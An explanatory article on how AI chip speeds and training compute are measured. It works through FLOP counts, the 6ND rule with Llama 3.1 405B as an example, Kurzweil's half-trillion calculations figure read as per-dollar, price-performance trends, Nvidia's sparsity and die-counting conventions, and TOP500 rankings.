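# AI Chip Speed and AI Progress: What the Half-Trillion Figure Measures and How Much Hardware Explains

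## Operations, chips and training compute

Modern AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on specialised chips such as those made by the American company Nvidia. Over the past fifteen years the chips have become much faster and developers have bought far more of them, but people disagree about how much of AI's progress this growth explains. In a 2024 TED talk, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil cited a new Nvidia chip that he said did half a trillion calculations per second, and he credited the growth of computing power with making large language models possible. Judging such a claim requires knowing what counts as a calculation and how many a language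 model takes.

### Counting arithmetic

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. AI programs mostly work on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is an amount of work, like a distance in kilometres, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like kilometres per hour. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, which are easy to confuse.

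AI chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts the pair as two FLOP because chip makers' specification sheets generally do. Some software tools for measuring programs count it as one, so two correct figures for the same job can differ by a factor of two.

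The rates run over a very wide range:

- A billion (10⁹) FLOP/s is the speed of one arithmetic unit that completes one operation at every tick of a one-gigahertz clock.
- A trillion (10¹²) FLOP/s is roughly one graphics chip of the early 2010s. For the chips that AI researchers used in 2012, Epoch AI gives an average peak of 1.6 trillion on 32-bit numbers.
- A quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP/s is one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites a peak of 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers.
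- A quintillion (10¹⁸) FLOP/s takes a large cluster. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 language models, 16,384 H100s sustained about 400 trillion each while training the largest model, or 6.6 quintillion together.

### Matrix multiplication and parallel chips

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each output number, the chip multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds up the results. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights, each used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about 2 × N × M operations. This calculation is the product of a matrix and a vector, or of two matrices when the layer processes many input lists at once. The original Transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend, has layers with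 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. One such layer has 4.2 million weights and requires 8.4 million operations for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

Attention, the Transformer's other main component, relates each token to the others in the text and also consists mostly of matrix products. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that the remaining operations, such as normalisation, require so little compute that an estimate can leave them out.

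This work suits a special chip because the 4,096 outputs do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at once. A general processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores and devotes much of its circuitry to running varied instructions quickly, for instance by predicting which branch of a program comes next. This helps an operating system but is nearly useless for a matrix product, where the next step is always known. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Engineers first designed GPUs to compute the pixels of an image, but the same layout suits neural networks. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, omits the graphics circuitry and arranges its units in a grid for multiplying matrices. Chips like GPUs and TPUs are commonly called accelerators. Epoch AI keeps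 a database of more than 180 accelerators, which excludes CPUs.

### Number formats

A chip can do more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits (binary digits), because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. But fewer bits also make the numbers less precise. The standard 32-bit format stores 2.4 as 2.4000001. In a common 8-bit format, the closest values are 2.25 and 2.5, so 2.4 becomes 2.5. In a common 4-bit format, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 2.4 becomes 2. Engineers reduce the error by storing a shared scale factor with each group of numbers, but each 4-bit number still has only sixteen possible patterns.

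Neural networks tolerate lower-precision numbers surprisingly well. Erben and colleagues report that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, and that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers. They describe 16 bits as the norm for training, at least among developers who publish, and 8 bits as promising. Developers can often use fewer bits once training is over. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) used a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the weights take up 35 gigabytes instead of the 140 they would need at 16 bits.

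Tallies of training compute count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The European Commission (2025) asks for this in its guidelines for AI developers, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the institute's model database, follows the same convention. Switching from 16 to 8 bits can therefore halve the time a job takes without changing its FLOP count.

### Training, inference and the factor of six

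To train a language model, developers show it text and have it predict each next token. The loss measures the model's error, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The forward pass computes the prediction from the input. The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer questions, needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the weights.

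The cost of both follows from the layer arithmetic. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, because for each layer the chip has to compute two things, the effect of the weights on the loss and the effect of the layer's inputs, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass did. That makes 6N per token. For D tokens of training text:

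**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this derivation, and the rule is still standard. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ published in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). This match confirms the rule less than it seems to, because published totals are often calculated with the same rule.

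The rule needs care in two cases. The first is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N must count only the active ones. In the table of recent open models in *UberWeb* (2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, which over 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overstate the compute about thirtyfold. The second case is long text, because the rule leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. For the largest Llama 3 model, the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues adds about 4 per cent to the estimate when the model processes 8,192 tokens at a time, as it did in most of its training, but about two thirds at 131,072 tokens.

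That model, Llama 3.1 405B, is old by now (Meta released it in July 2024) but unusually well documented, which makes it a good worked example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This agrees with the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, one H100 does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. Dividing the total by that daily output gives about 1.1 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. With 16,384 chips, that would take 67 days of continuous running. The actual run cannot have matched this exactly, because Meta used 8,192 chips for part of it and lost time to hardware faults.

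Inference takes about a third as many operations per token as training. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* used a calculated 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to process 1.56 billion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter Llama across all its experiments, which matches the expected two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have to process about 47 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training.

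### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical rule for how a model's loss falls as its training compute increases. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss above some floor by about the same fraction.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the loss as L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to data. Using a formula without a floor, Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for models whose size suited the available compute. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and twice the compute lowers it by a little over 3 per cent. These small returns are the main reason developers think in multiples of compute rather than increments. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that the slope differs between experimental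 settings, so the law is a local fit rather than a universal theorem.

Still, developers stake a great deal of money on it. Before training its largest model, Meta's team trained small ones with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and extended the fitted curve to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four thousand times the largest test. The curve suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built. Because loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, the team had to fit a second curve from loss to scores on a test of reasoning questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the combined forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

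### Four factors of training compute

The 6ND rule starts from the model. One can also start from the machines, and then training compute is a product of four factors:

**training compute = peak throughput per chip × number of chips × time × utilisation**

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip could do in a given number format if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real job uses for the model's own arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs. Both Erben and colleagues and the European Commission give the identity as a way to estimate training compute. The estimate can matter legally because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

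A small academic run makes a useful comparison with Meta's, because both used the H100:

| | *Deep Ignorance* model | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, 16-bit | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1 |
| Number of chips | 128 | 16,384 | 128 |
| Time | 5.1 days | 67 days (calculated) | 13 |
| Utilisation | 56% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,200 |

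Meta's run used about 1,200 times as much compute, and none of the difference came from a faster chip. The first row would also change between runs several years apart, so anyone who credits "hardware" with the growth in compute needs to specify which row they mean.

When a developer publishes only the chip time, the identity can still give an estimate of training compute if the other values are assumed. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an earlier Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent utilisation and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Because this method depends on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has the details. Its figures usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*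 (2022) explains that researchers seldom report the compute they used for earlier experiments, which adds to the total needed to develop a new model.

The identity also doesn't measure what the operations achieve. Epoch AI names algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of progress in machine learning, but says their relative importance is less obvious. Their effects are hard to separate in Llama 3, for example. Its largest model took almost fifty times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, but Meta had also improved the quality of the training text and increased it from 1.8 trillion to about 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports little change to the architecture and credits the better results mainly to the data and the larger scale, but does not say how much each of those two contributed.

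## The half-trillion claim and the price of computation

The half-trillion figure comes from a chart of computing power that Kurzweil has kept for some 45 years. In *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) cited three points from it. The first, for 1939, was 0.000007 calculations per second "per constant dollar", meaning a dollar adjusted for inflation. The other two were "a Google computer" at 130 billion calculations per second and the new Nvidia chip at half a trillion. He put the whole rise at 75 quadrillion-fold (7.5 × 10¹⁶). He stated only the 1939 figure per dollar, so a listener would naturally take the other two as the speeds of whole machines and conclude that one Nvidia chip was almost four times as fast as a Google computer.

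### The missing unit

Dividing the later figures by the one for 1939 gives:

5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (7 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁶

1.3 × 10¹¹ ÷ (7 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁶

Allowing for rounding, the half trillion yields the 75 quadrillion in the talk. The 130 billion yields the "20 quadrillion" that Kurzweil gave in *AI escape velocity*, a conversation with the venture capital firm Bessemer, when his chart still ended with the Google machine. These ratios make sense only if both numbers have the same unit, so the two recent figures must also be per dollar.

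The arithmetic shows only that Kurzweil divided one number by the other, but his wording elsewhere shows that the figures are per constant dollar. He told Bessemer that the chart plots the power of computers "per constant dollar", and gave the Google figure as 130 billion "calculations per dollar". He also used "per constant dollar" for the Nvidia chip in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, according to a machine-made transcript in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*. The transcript garbles the number as 0.00005, but the next sentence gives the 75-quadrillion rise.

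Kurzweil is not always careful with these figures. In a June radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he paired the 75-quadrillion rise with 135 billion calculations per second, but that speed would give a rise of only 19 quadrillion. He seems to have combined the newer growth factor with the older machine's speed.

### Reconstructing the two points

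Reconstructing the two figures from specifications and prices requires inferring the prices Kurzweil used. The Google machine is the easier one to identify. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the data appendix of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* ends with the TPU v5e, a Google chip from 2023. *TPUv5e* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) describes a small, low-power chip with a peak of 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which customers can rent singly or in groups of up to 256. At a price of about $3,000, one chip provides 130 billion operations per second per dollar.

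Google did not sell the chip at retail, so that price is hard to check. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated $4,730, partly from rental rates, which would give 83 billion per dollar. That is only roughly the right size. By the same post's figures, Nvidia's H100 reaches 129 billion per dollar at its highest 8-bit rate, so no one could have identified the chip from the number alone.

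The Nvidia point probably refers to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, shortly before the talk. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* compares chips in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Its figures imply about 1.1 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar for the GB200, a Blackwell chip. Dividing by four gives 270 billion 4-bit operations. Nvidia's highest advertised rate, which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications, doubles this to 540 billion. Half a trillion is therefore about what one would expect, although Kurzweil must have worked from an early price, since Epoch AI records no GB200 sales before the last quarter of 2024.

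The "Google computer" was therefore probably a single small chip, and the step to Nvidia's chip compares computation per dollar. Even that comparison overstates the newer chip's advantage. The TPU v5e delivered 130 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, or about 1.0 × 10¹² bit-operations, almost the same as the GB200. With the forum's higher price for the Google chip, the gain would be about 60 per cent. In either case, most or all of the fourfold step would come from counting smaller operations and skipped ones.

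The slip in the talk makes the hardware sound far weaker than it is. A chip doing half a trillion calculations per second would have been slow even in 2012, when the chips that AI researchers used averaged three times that rate on 32-bit numbers. The TPU v5e runs at nearly 800 times the half-trillion rate on 8-bit numbers, and the H100 at about 2,000 times that rate on 16-bit numbers.

### How the chart chooses its points

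Kurzweil told Bessemer that he took "the leading computer" of each year. The investor Steve Jurvetson maintains an extended version of the chart that covers 128 years and a 10²¹-fold rise in computation per dollar. steve.blog's *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024) presents this version and mentions "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. The point at the top right is a prediction for 2026, not a measurement, and shows what a chip from the company Mythic could do if it were made with a newer process.

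It is reasonable to plot the best machine available, but most buyers get less computation per dollar. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10¹². Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit. Any chart that compares the price-performance of TPUs and GPUs has this problem.

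Selecting only the best machines raises the measured performance per dollar but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the chips, but only every 2.95 years among those that offered the most per dollar in their month of release.

I think the bigger problem is that the thing being counted changes.

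A calculation on a 1939 relay machine has little in common with an 8-bit multiplication on an AI chip, and even within one year the choice of operation can decide which machine leads. According to the specifications in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and the replies to it, AMD's $270 RX 7600 graphics card does about 80 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar, against 52 billion for Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090. But the Nvidia card's dedicated matrix units do 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 413 billion per dollar. Counted that way, the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does three times as many operations per second per dollar as Kurzweil's 2023 data point for Google.

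Economists have tried to measure computing in a constant unit. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes the method William Nordhaus used for his price series, which reaches back to calculation by hand. He weighted instructions by type and converted them to 32-bit equivalents, then calculated a cost of use from assumed interest, depreciation and 2,000 hours of operation a year. This makes old and new machines easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how useful each operation was.

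### The measured pace

A 75-quadrillion-fold rise is 56 doublings, or one every 1.5 years over the 85 years from 1939 to 2024. Other long-run estimates vary with the operation counted. In Epoch AI's survey of earlier work, Nordhaus's series doubles every 1.6 years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions per dollar and 2.3 years when they counted floating-point operations. Over 85 years, their instruction trend would multiply computing per dollar by about 10¹⁵ and their floating-point trend by about 10¹¹. Kurzweil's chart is in line with the estimates based on instructions, and its total depends heavily on choices such as which operation to count.

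The data for more recent decades are better but still have problems. The research project AI Impacts (2017) found that benchmarks with the same name could give substantially different results at different times, and that many machines had no clear release price. It also warned that its remaining errors were probably biased towards believable answers, because the researchers had looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable. It estimated recent GPU progress at a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the tenfold gain every four years it gave for the preceding quarter century.

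Coyle and Hampton reused Epoch AI's GPU data, so their result is not independent of Epoch AI's. But they allowed the trend to change in 2015 and found a marked slowdown. They took CPU performance from standard benchmarks and found that the cost of computation on CPUs hardly fell after 2015. The table converts all these rates to doubling times.

| Series | Period | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
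|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, leading machines | 1939–2024 | 1.5 years |
| AI Impacts, long-run trend | 75 years | 2.4 years |
| AI Impacts, later part of that trend | 25 years | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs, 32-bit | roughly the decade to 2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
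| Epoch AI, AI chips, adjusted for bits | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The 32-bit series probably understate what AI developers gained, because they miss the extra speed that chips offer at 16 bits and below. The 2023–2025 series avoids this by counting bit-operations, and it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It shows performance per dollar growing by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 66 per cent. But it covers only twelve quarters. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The series also relies on peak specifications and a single representative price for most chips.

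Kurzweil's chart correctly shows that computing per dollar has long grown roughly exponentially, through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But the trend is not the "absolutely straight line" he described in the interview with Science Friday, because the doubling time has varied about threefold even among the estimates in the table.

### Is the growth itself speeding up?

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, his appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that the line bends upwards on a logarithmic chart, where a constant doubling time would make it straight. His reason was that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, and others call it super-exponential.

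Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, the computing power V that a unit of money buys and the knowledge W of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then dW/dt = c₂V, and both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added the resources N that society spends on computing, which also grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The relative growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially.

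The model leaves out any tendency for improvements to become harder to find. Letters from Prometheus makes this objection to accelerating progress in general: growth can keep speeding up only if capabilities accumulate faster than difficulties do. Whether they have is a question for the data, and Kurzweil's appendix supplied a formula that makes it testable. With S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, he fitted the twentieth-century machines with

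log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 10¹⁶ for 2023, which was Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. The Google point on his later chart is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, about 80 times lower and a level the formula had predicted for 2017. The formula's value for 2024 is still more than 40 times higher than the half-trillion chip's. Letters from Prometheus also notes the miss and suggests it may explain why Kurzweil's 2024 book makes no new numerical forecasts of this kind.

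The LessWrong post defended the accelerating curve. It argued that studies finding doubling times of two or three years look at a single technology, such as the GPU. In its account, every technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, and the long trend continues because a new technology takes over each time. The post added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's old plot, judged it to be on trend, and drew a curve by eye with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. By 2030, an ordinary exponential would make computing about 10 times cheaper, and the accelerating curve something like 1,000 times cheaper. The post stressed that these numbers were rough.

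The most damaging reply came from an AI researcher who had previously designed chips. Using a public list of the cheapest computing in each period, the researcher found that a hundredfold gain in computing per dollar took 6 years from 1997, 9 years from 2003, and 11 years from 2012. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years, which means growth was slowing. The card the post used as evidence came at the end of the slowest interval. It also falls more than a hundredfold short of Kurzweil's 2005 formula, so it seems unlikely to be on the same trend.

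Another commenter raised physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The commenter estimated that thermal noise would raise the practical requirement to over a hundred times that minimum. Stacking transistors in layers adds room but does not make each one more efficient. The post's author answered that the chart also depends on price, which can fall even if the chip does not improve.

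That answer is partly convincing, especially as Nvidia's margins were very high. One commenter thought competitive pricing could improve the H100's figure tenfold. The former chip designer doubted this because the cost estimates behind it seemed to omit research and perhaps testing and packaging. AMD, which made the card in the post, had an operating income of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices. In any case, a company can give up its profit margin only once, which would shift the curve upwards without making it bend.

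The argument from new technologies is harder to dismiss, since nobody can rule out a replacement for today's chips. But the leading machines had already moved from CPUs to GPUs and then towards specialised chips like TPUs after Kurzweil fitted his formula, and they still fell behind it. Progress since the post has also been slower than the formula implies. The formula gives a gain of about eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold for the average dollar, and counting each 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one could at most double that. If performance per dollar kept growing at 49 per cent a year, it would rise about 16-fold between 2023 and 2030. At the top of the confidence interval, the gain would be about 35-fold, far below 1,000-fold.

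## What an advertised speed counts

In its datasheet for the H100, Nvidia (2023) lists eight arithmetic speeds for the standard version of the chip. The slowest is 34 trillion operations per second and the fastest is 3,958 trillion, 116 times as many. All eight are peak speeds, but they differ in the number format, the circuits that do the work, and whether the total includes multiplications that the chip skips.

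### Formats and circuits

A chip's peak speed is calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can complete per clock tick and by the clock speed. According to Nvidia's architecture guide (2022), the H100 has 16,896 general-purpose units for 32-bit numbers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, so at about 1.98 gigahertz they reach the 67 trillion operations per second in the datasheet.

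The chip also has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Each multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds up the products, doing roughly a thousand 16-bit operations per tick. In Nvidia's preliminary figures from 2022, the general units did 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the Tensor Cores did 1,000 trillion. The Tensor Core figure applies only to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic.

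The format in a specification describes the input numbers. Tensor Cores usually keep the running total in a longer format so that rounding errors don't build up. Those on the A100, the H100's predecessor, multiply 8-bit integers but add up the products in 32 bits, according to *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a paper by Mishra, Albericio Latorre and other Nvidia engineers.

The table gives the H100's peaks in trillions of operations per second.

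| Format | Circuits | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | general units | 34 | – |
| 64-bit | matrix units | 67 | – |
| 32-bit | general units | 67 | – |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | matrix units | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit | matrix units | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | matrix units | 1,979 | 3,958 |

For the last three rows, the datasheet gives only the right-hand column, with a footnote that reads "With sparsity". Nvidia states in another edition of the datasheet that the dense rates are half as high. The 989 trillion used in both the Llama 3 and *Deep Ignorance* calculations is therefore the correct dense rate for 16-bit numbers, although the 989 in the datasheet is the rate for TF32 with sparsity. The 16-bit sparse peak is twice the 16-bit dense peak, and the 8-bit sparse peak is twice as high again, so two people can correctly quote peaks for the H100 that differ fourfold.

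### Multiplications that never happen

Sparsity means that many of a model's weights are zero. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero, but only if the zeros' positions are known in advance. Mishra and colleagues note that when the zeros are randomly placed, removing even 95 per cent of the weights may bring no speedup on a GPU. Nvidia therefore uses a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero.

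Suppose four weights, 0.9, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.4, multiply the inputs a, b, c and d. Removing the two weights closest to zero leaves 0.9a − 0.4d, which takes two multiplications instead of four. The chip stores the two remaining weights, each with a two-bit label giving its position in the group. The matrix unit uses the labels to pick out a and d, and finishes the group in half the time. The advertised rate still includes all four multiplications, so it doubles, although the chip does no more arithmetic per second.

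Storage shrinks as well, though not quite by half. Four 16-bit weights take 64 bits, while the compressed group takes 36.

An ordinary model's zeros don't follow this pattern, so developers have to put them there. Mishra and colleagues trained each model normally, set the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, and repeated the whole training run with those zeros fixed in place. This preserved accuracy across a range of networks. They described the speedup as "up to" twofold and came close to that only with large matrices.

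Recent results for language models are less encouraging. *SlideSparse* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3, an open language model, after identical fine-tuning and judged 2:4 too aggressive for reasoning tasks. Removing two weights in eight preserved accuracy better, but Nvidia's chips cannot accelerate that pattern. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared two ways to gain speed: adding 2:4 sparsity and moving to shorter numbers. When the hardware supported a shorter format, switching to it was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity. At the shortest format, sparsity made the model's main layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, but only retraining could restore the lost quality. Reasoning recovered much later than simple text prediction.

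On Blackwell chips, Qin's retraining recovered none of the loss from sparse 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's highest Blackwell figure is for this kind of arithmetic, and Kurzweil's half trillion per dollar probably is too.

The speedup also depends on the job. *SpenseGPT* (2026) measured nearly twice the speed on a Blackwell chip when the chip processed many inputs together, but with few inputs the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) found that a vision model with 2:4 sparsity ran at 0.8 times its normal speed on an A100 and 0.5 times on an H100. A speedup is even harder to get in training because, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the backward pass uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros no longer line up the way the hardware requires.

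*NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), says that "no one uses" 2:4 sparsity. That is a slight exaggeration, but the dense figure is the sensible default. The choice of figure also affects how efficient a training run appears. Meta's 40 per cent utilisation with Llama 3.1 405B would be 20 per cent if measured against the sparse peak.

### What counts as one GPU

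Patel and colleagues call Nvidia's conventions "Jensen Math", after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The first rule is to quote sparse speeds. The second is to add both directions of a data link, so a connection that carries 900 gigabytes per second each way is listed as 1.8 terabytes per second.

The third concerns what counts as a GPU. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component, which may contain several dies. Nvidia counted a two-die Blackwell package as one GPU, so its rack with 72 of them is called the GB200 NVL72. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead for the next generation, Rubin, so a rack with 72 two-die packages would be called the NVL144.

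Patel and colleagues expected each Rubin package to do 50 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second, more than three times its predecessor's speed. At that speed the rack does 3.6 quintillion, whether one counts 72 GPUs at 50 quadrillion each or 144 at 25 quadrillion. But anyone who compared a Rubin die with a Blackwell package would see only half the speedup. The new convention of counting each die as a GPU does not seem to have lasted, since a later SemiAnalysis article, *TPU InferenceX Full Steam*, calls the rack "Rubin NVL72".

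Similarly, Nvidia's 2023 H100 datasheet listed the H100 NVL at 7,916 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure covered two cards, according to a footnote. Nvidia's current table lists the speed of one card, 3,341 trillion.

Whole systems differ even more in size. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh gen Ironwood TPU* compares a group of Google's Ironwood chips, at 42.5 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, with an Nvidia GB300 rack, at 0.36 quintillion. Google's system is 118 times as fast but has 128 times as many chips (9,216 versus 72), so Nvidia's hardware is slightly faster per package.

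### A gaming card against a data-centre chip

A dispute in the replies to the LessWrong post on accelerating price-performance depended on these conventions. The post's author believed that Google's TPU v5e had overtaken GPUs in operations per dollar. A commenter objected that Nvidia's RTX 4090 did more 8-bit operations than the TPU for much less money. While checking this, the author found that the H100 could do over 3.9 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and conceded that it also beat the TPU.

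The author conceded too much by ranking the H100 above the TPU in speed per dollar. The H100's figure assumes sparsity, which doubles it, while Google's figure of 393 trillion operations per second for the TPU includes no such doubling. Without sparsity, and at the post's prices, the H100 performs about 64 billion operations per second per dollar rather than 129 billion, which puts it behind the TPU's 83 billion if the author's rough estimate of the TPU's price is right.

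The commenter, who suspected that the author had used a sparse rate, listed the gaming card's speeds separately. The card, an RTX 4090, does about 82 trillion operations per second on its general units. Its matrix units do 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, 661 trillion dense 8-bit operations or 1,321 trillion sparse 8-bit operations. The H100 is three times as fast in each of those matrix modes, but the gaming card is about 20 per cent faster on the general units. A careless comparison of the card's general rate with the H100's sparse 8-bit rate would make the H100 look 48 times as fast.

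The choice can reverse which chip offers more computation per dollar. If the H100's sparse 8-bit rate is compared with the gaming card's 32-bit rate, the H100 offers 2.5 times as much per dollar. If the sparse 8-bit rate is used for both, the gaming card offers more than six times as much as the H100. All of these rates are theoretical peaks, as the commenter pointed out.

### Supercomputer rankings

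TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published since 1993, avoids most of these problems by giving every machine the same test. In that test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), the machine solves a very large system of linear equations to 64-bit accuracy, and its score is the speed it sustains. The usual unit is the exaflop, a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second.

The list also gives each machine's theoretical peak, and ranking by peak instead of measured speed can change which machine comes first. In the June 2026 edition, TOP500 (2026) ranked China's LineShine first with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California with 1.809. But El Capitan's peak is 2.821 exaflops and LineShine's is 2.736, so El Capitan would have stayed first if the list ranked machines by peak speed.

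The world's fastest computer passed half a trillion operations per second on the HPL measure in 1997. The leader at the end of 1996, Japan's CP-PACS, had sustained 368 billion, although its peak speed was 614 billion. In June 1997 ASCI Red, a machine with thousands of processors at Sandia National Laboratories, sustained just over a trillion. Single graphics chips had passed half a trillion by 2008, measured by peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. They reached it in 64-bit arithmetic in about 2010, when Nvidia's Tesla C2050 had a peak speed of 515 billion.

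The conventions of supercomputing and AI now give very different speeds for the same machine. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the 2026 list, has an HPL score of 0.56 exaflops. It uses H100s, and its listed core count implies 14,400 of them if each server has eight, as is usual in Microsoft's cloud. Multiplying the number of chips by the largest figure in Nvidia's datasheet gives 57 exaflops, about a hundred times the HPL score.

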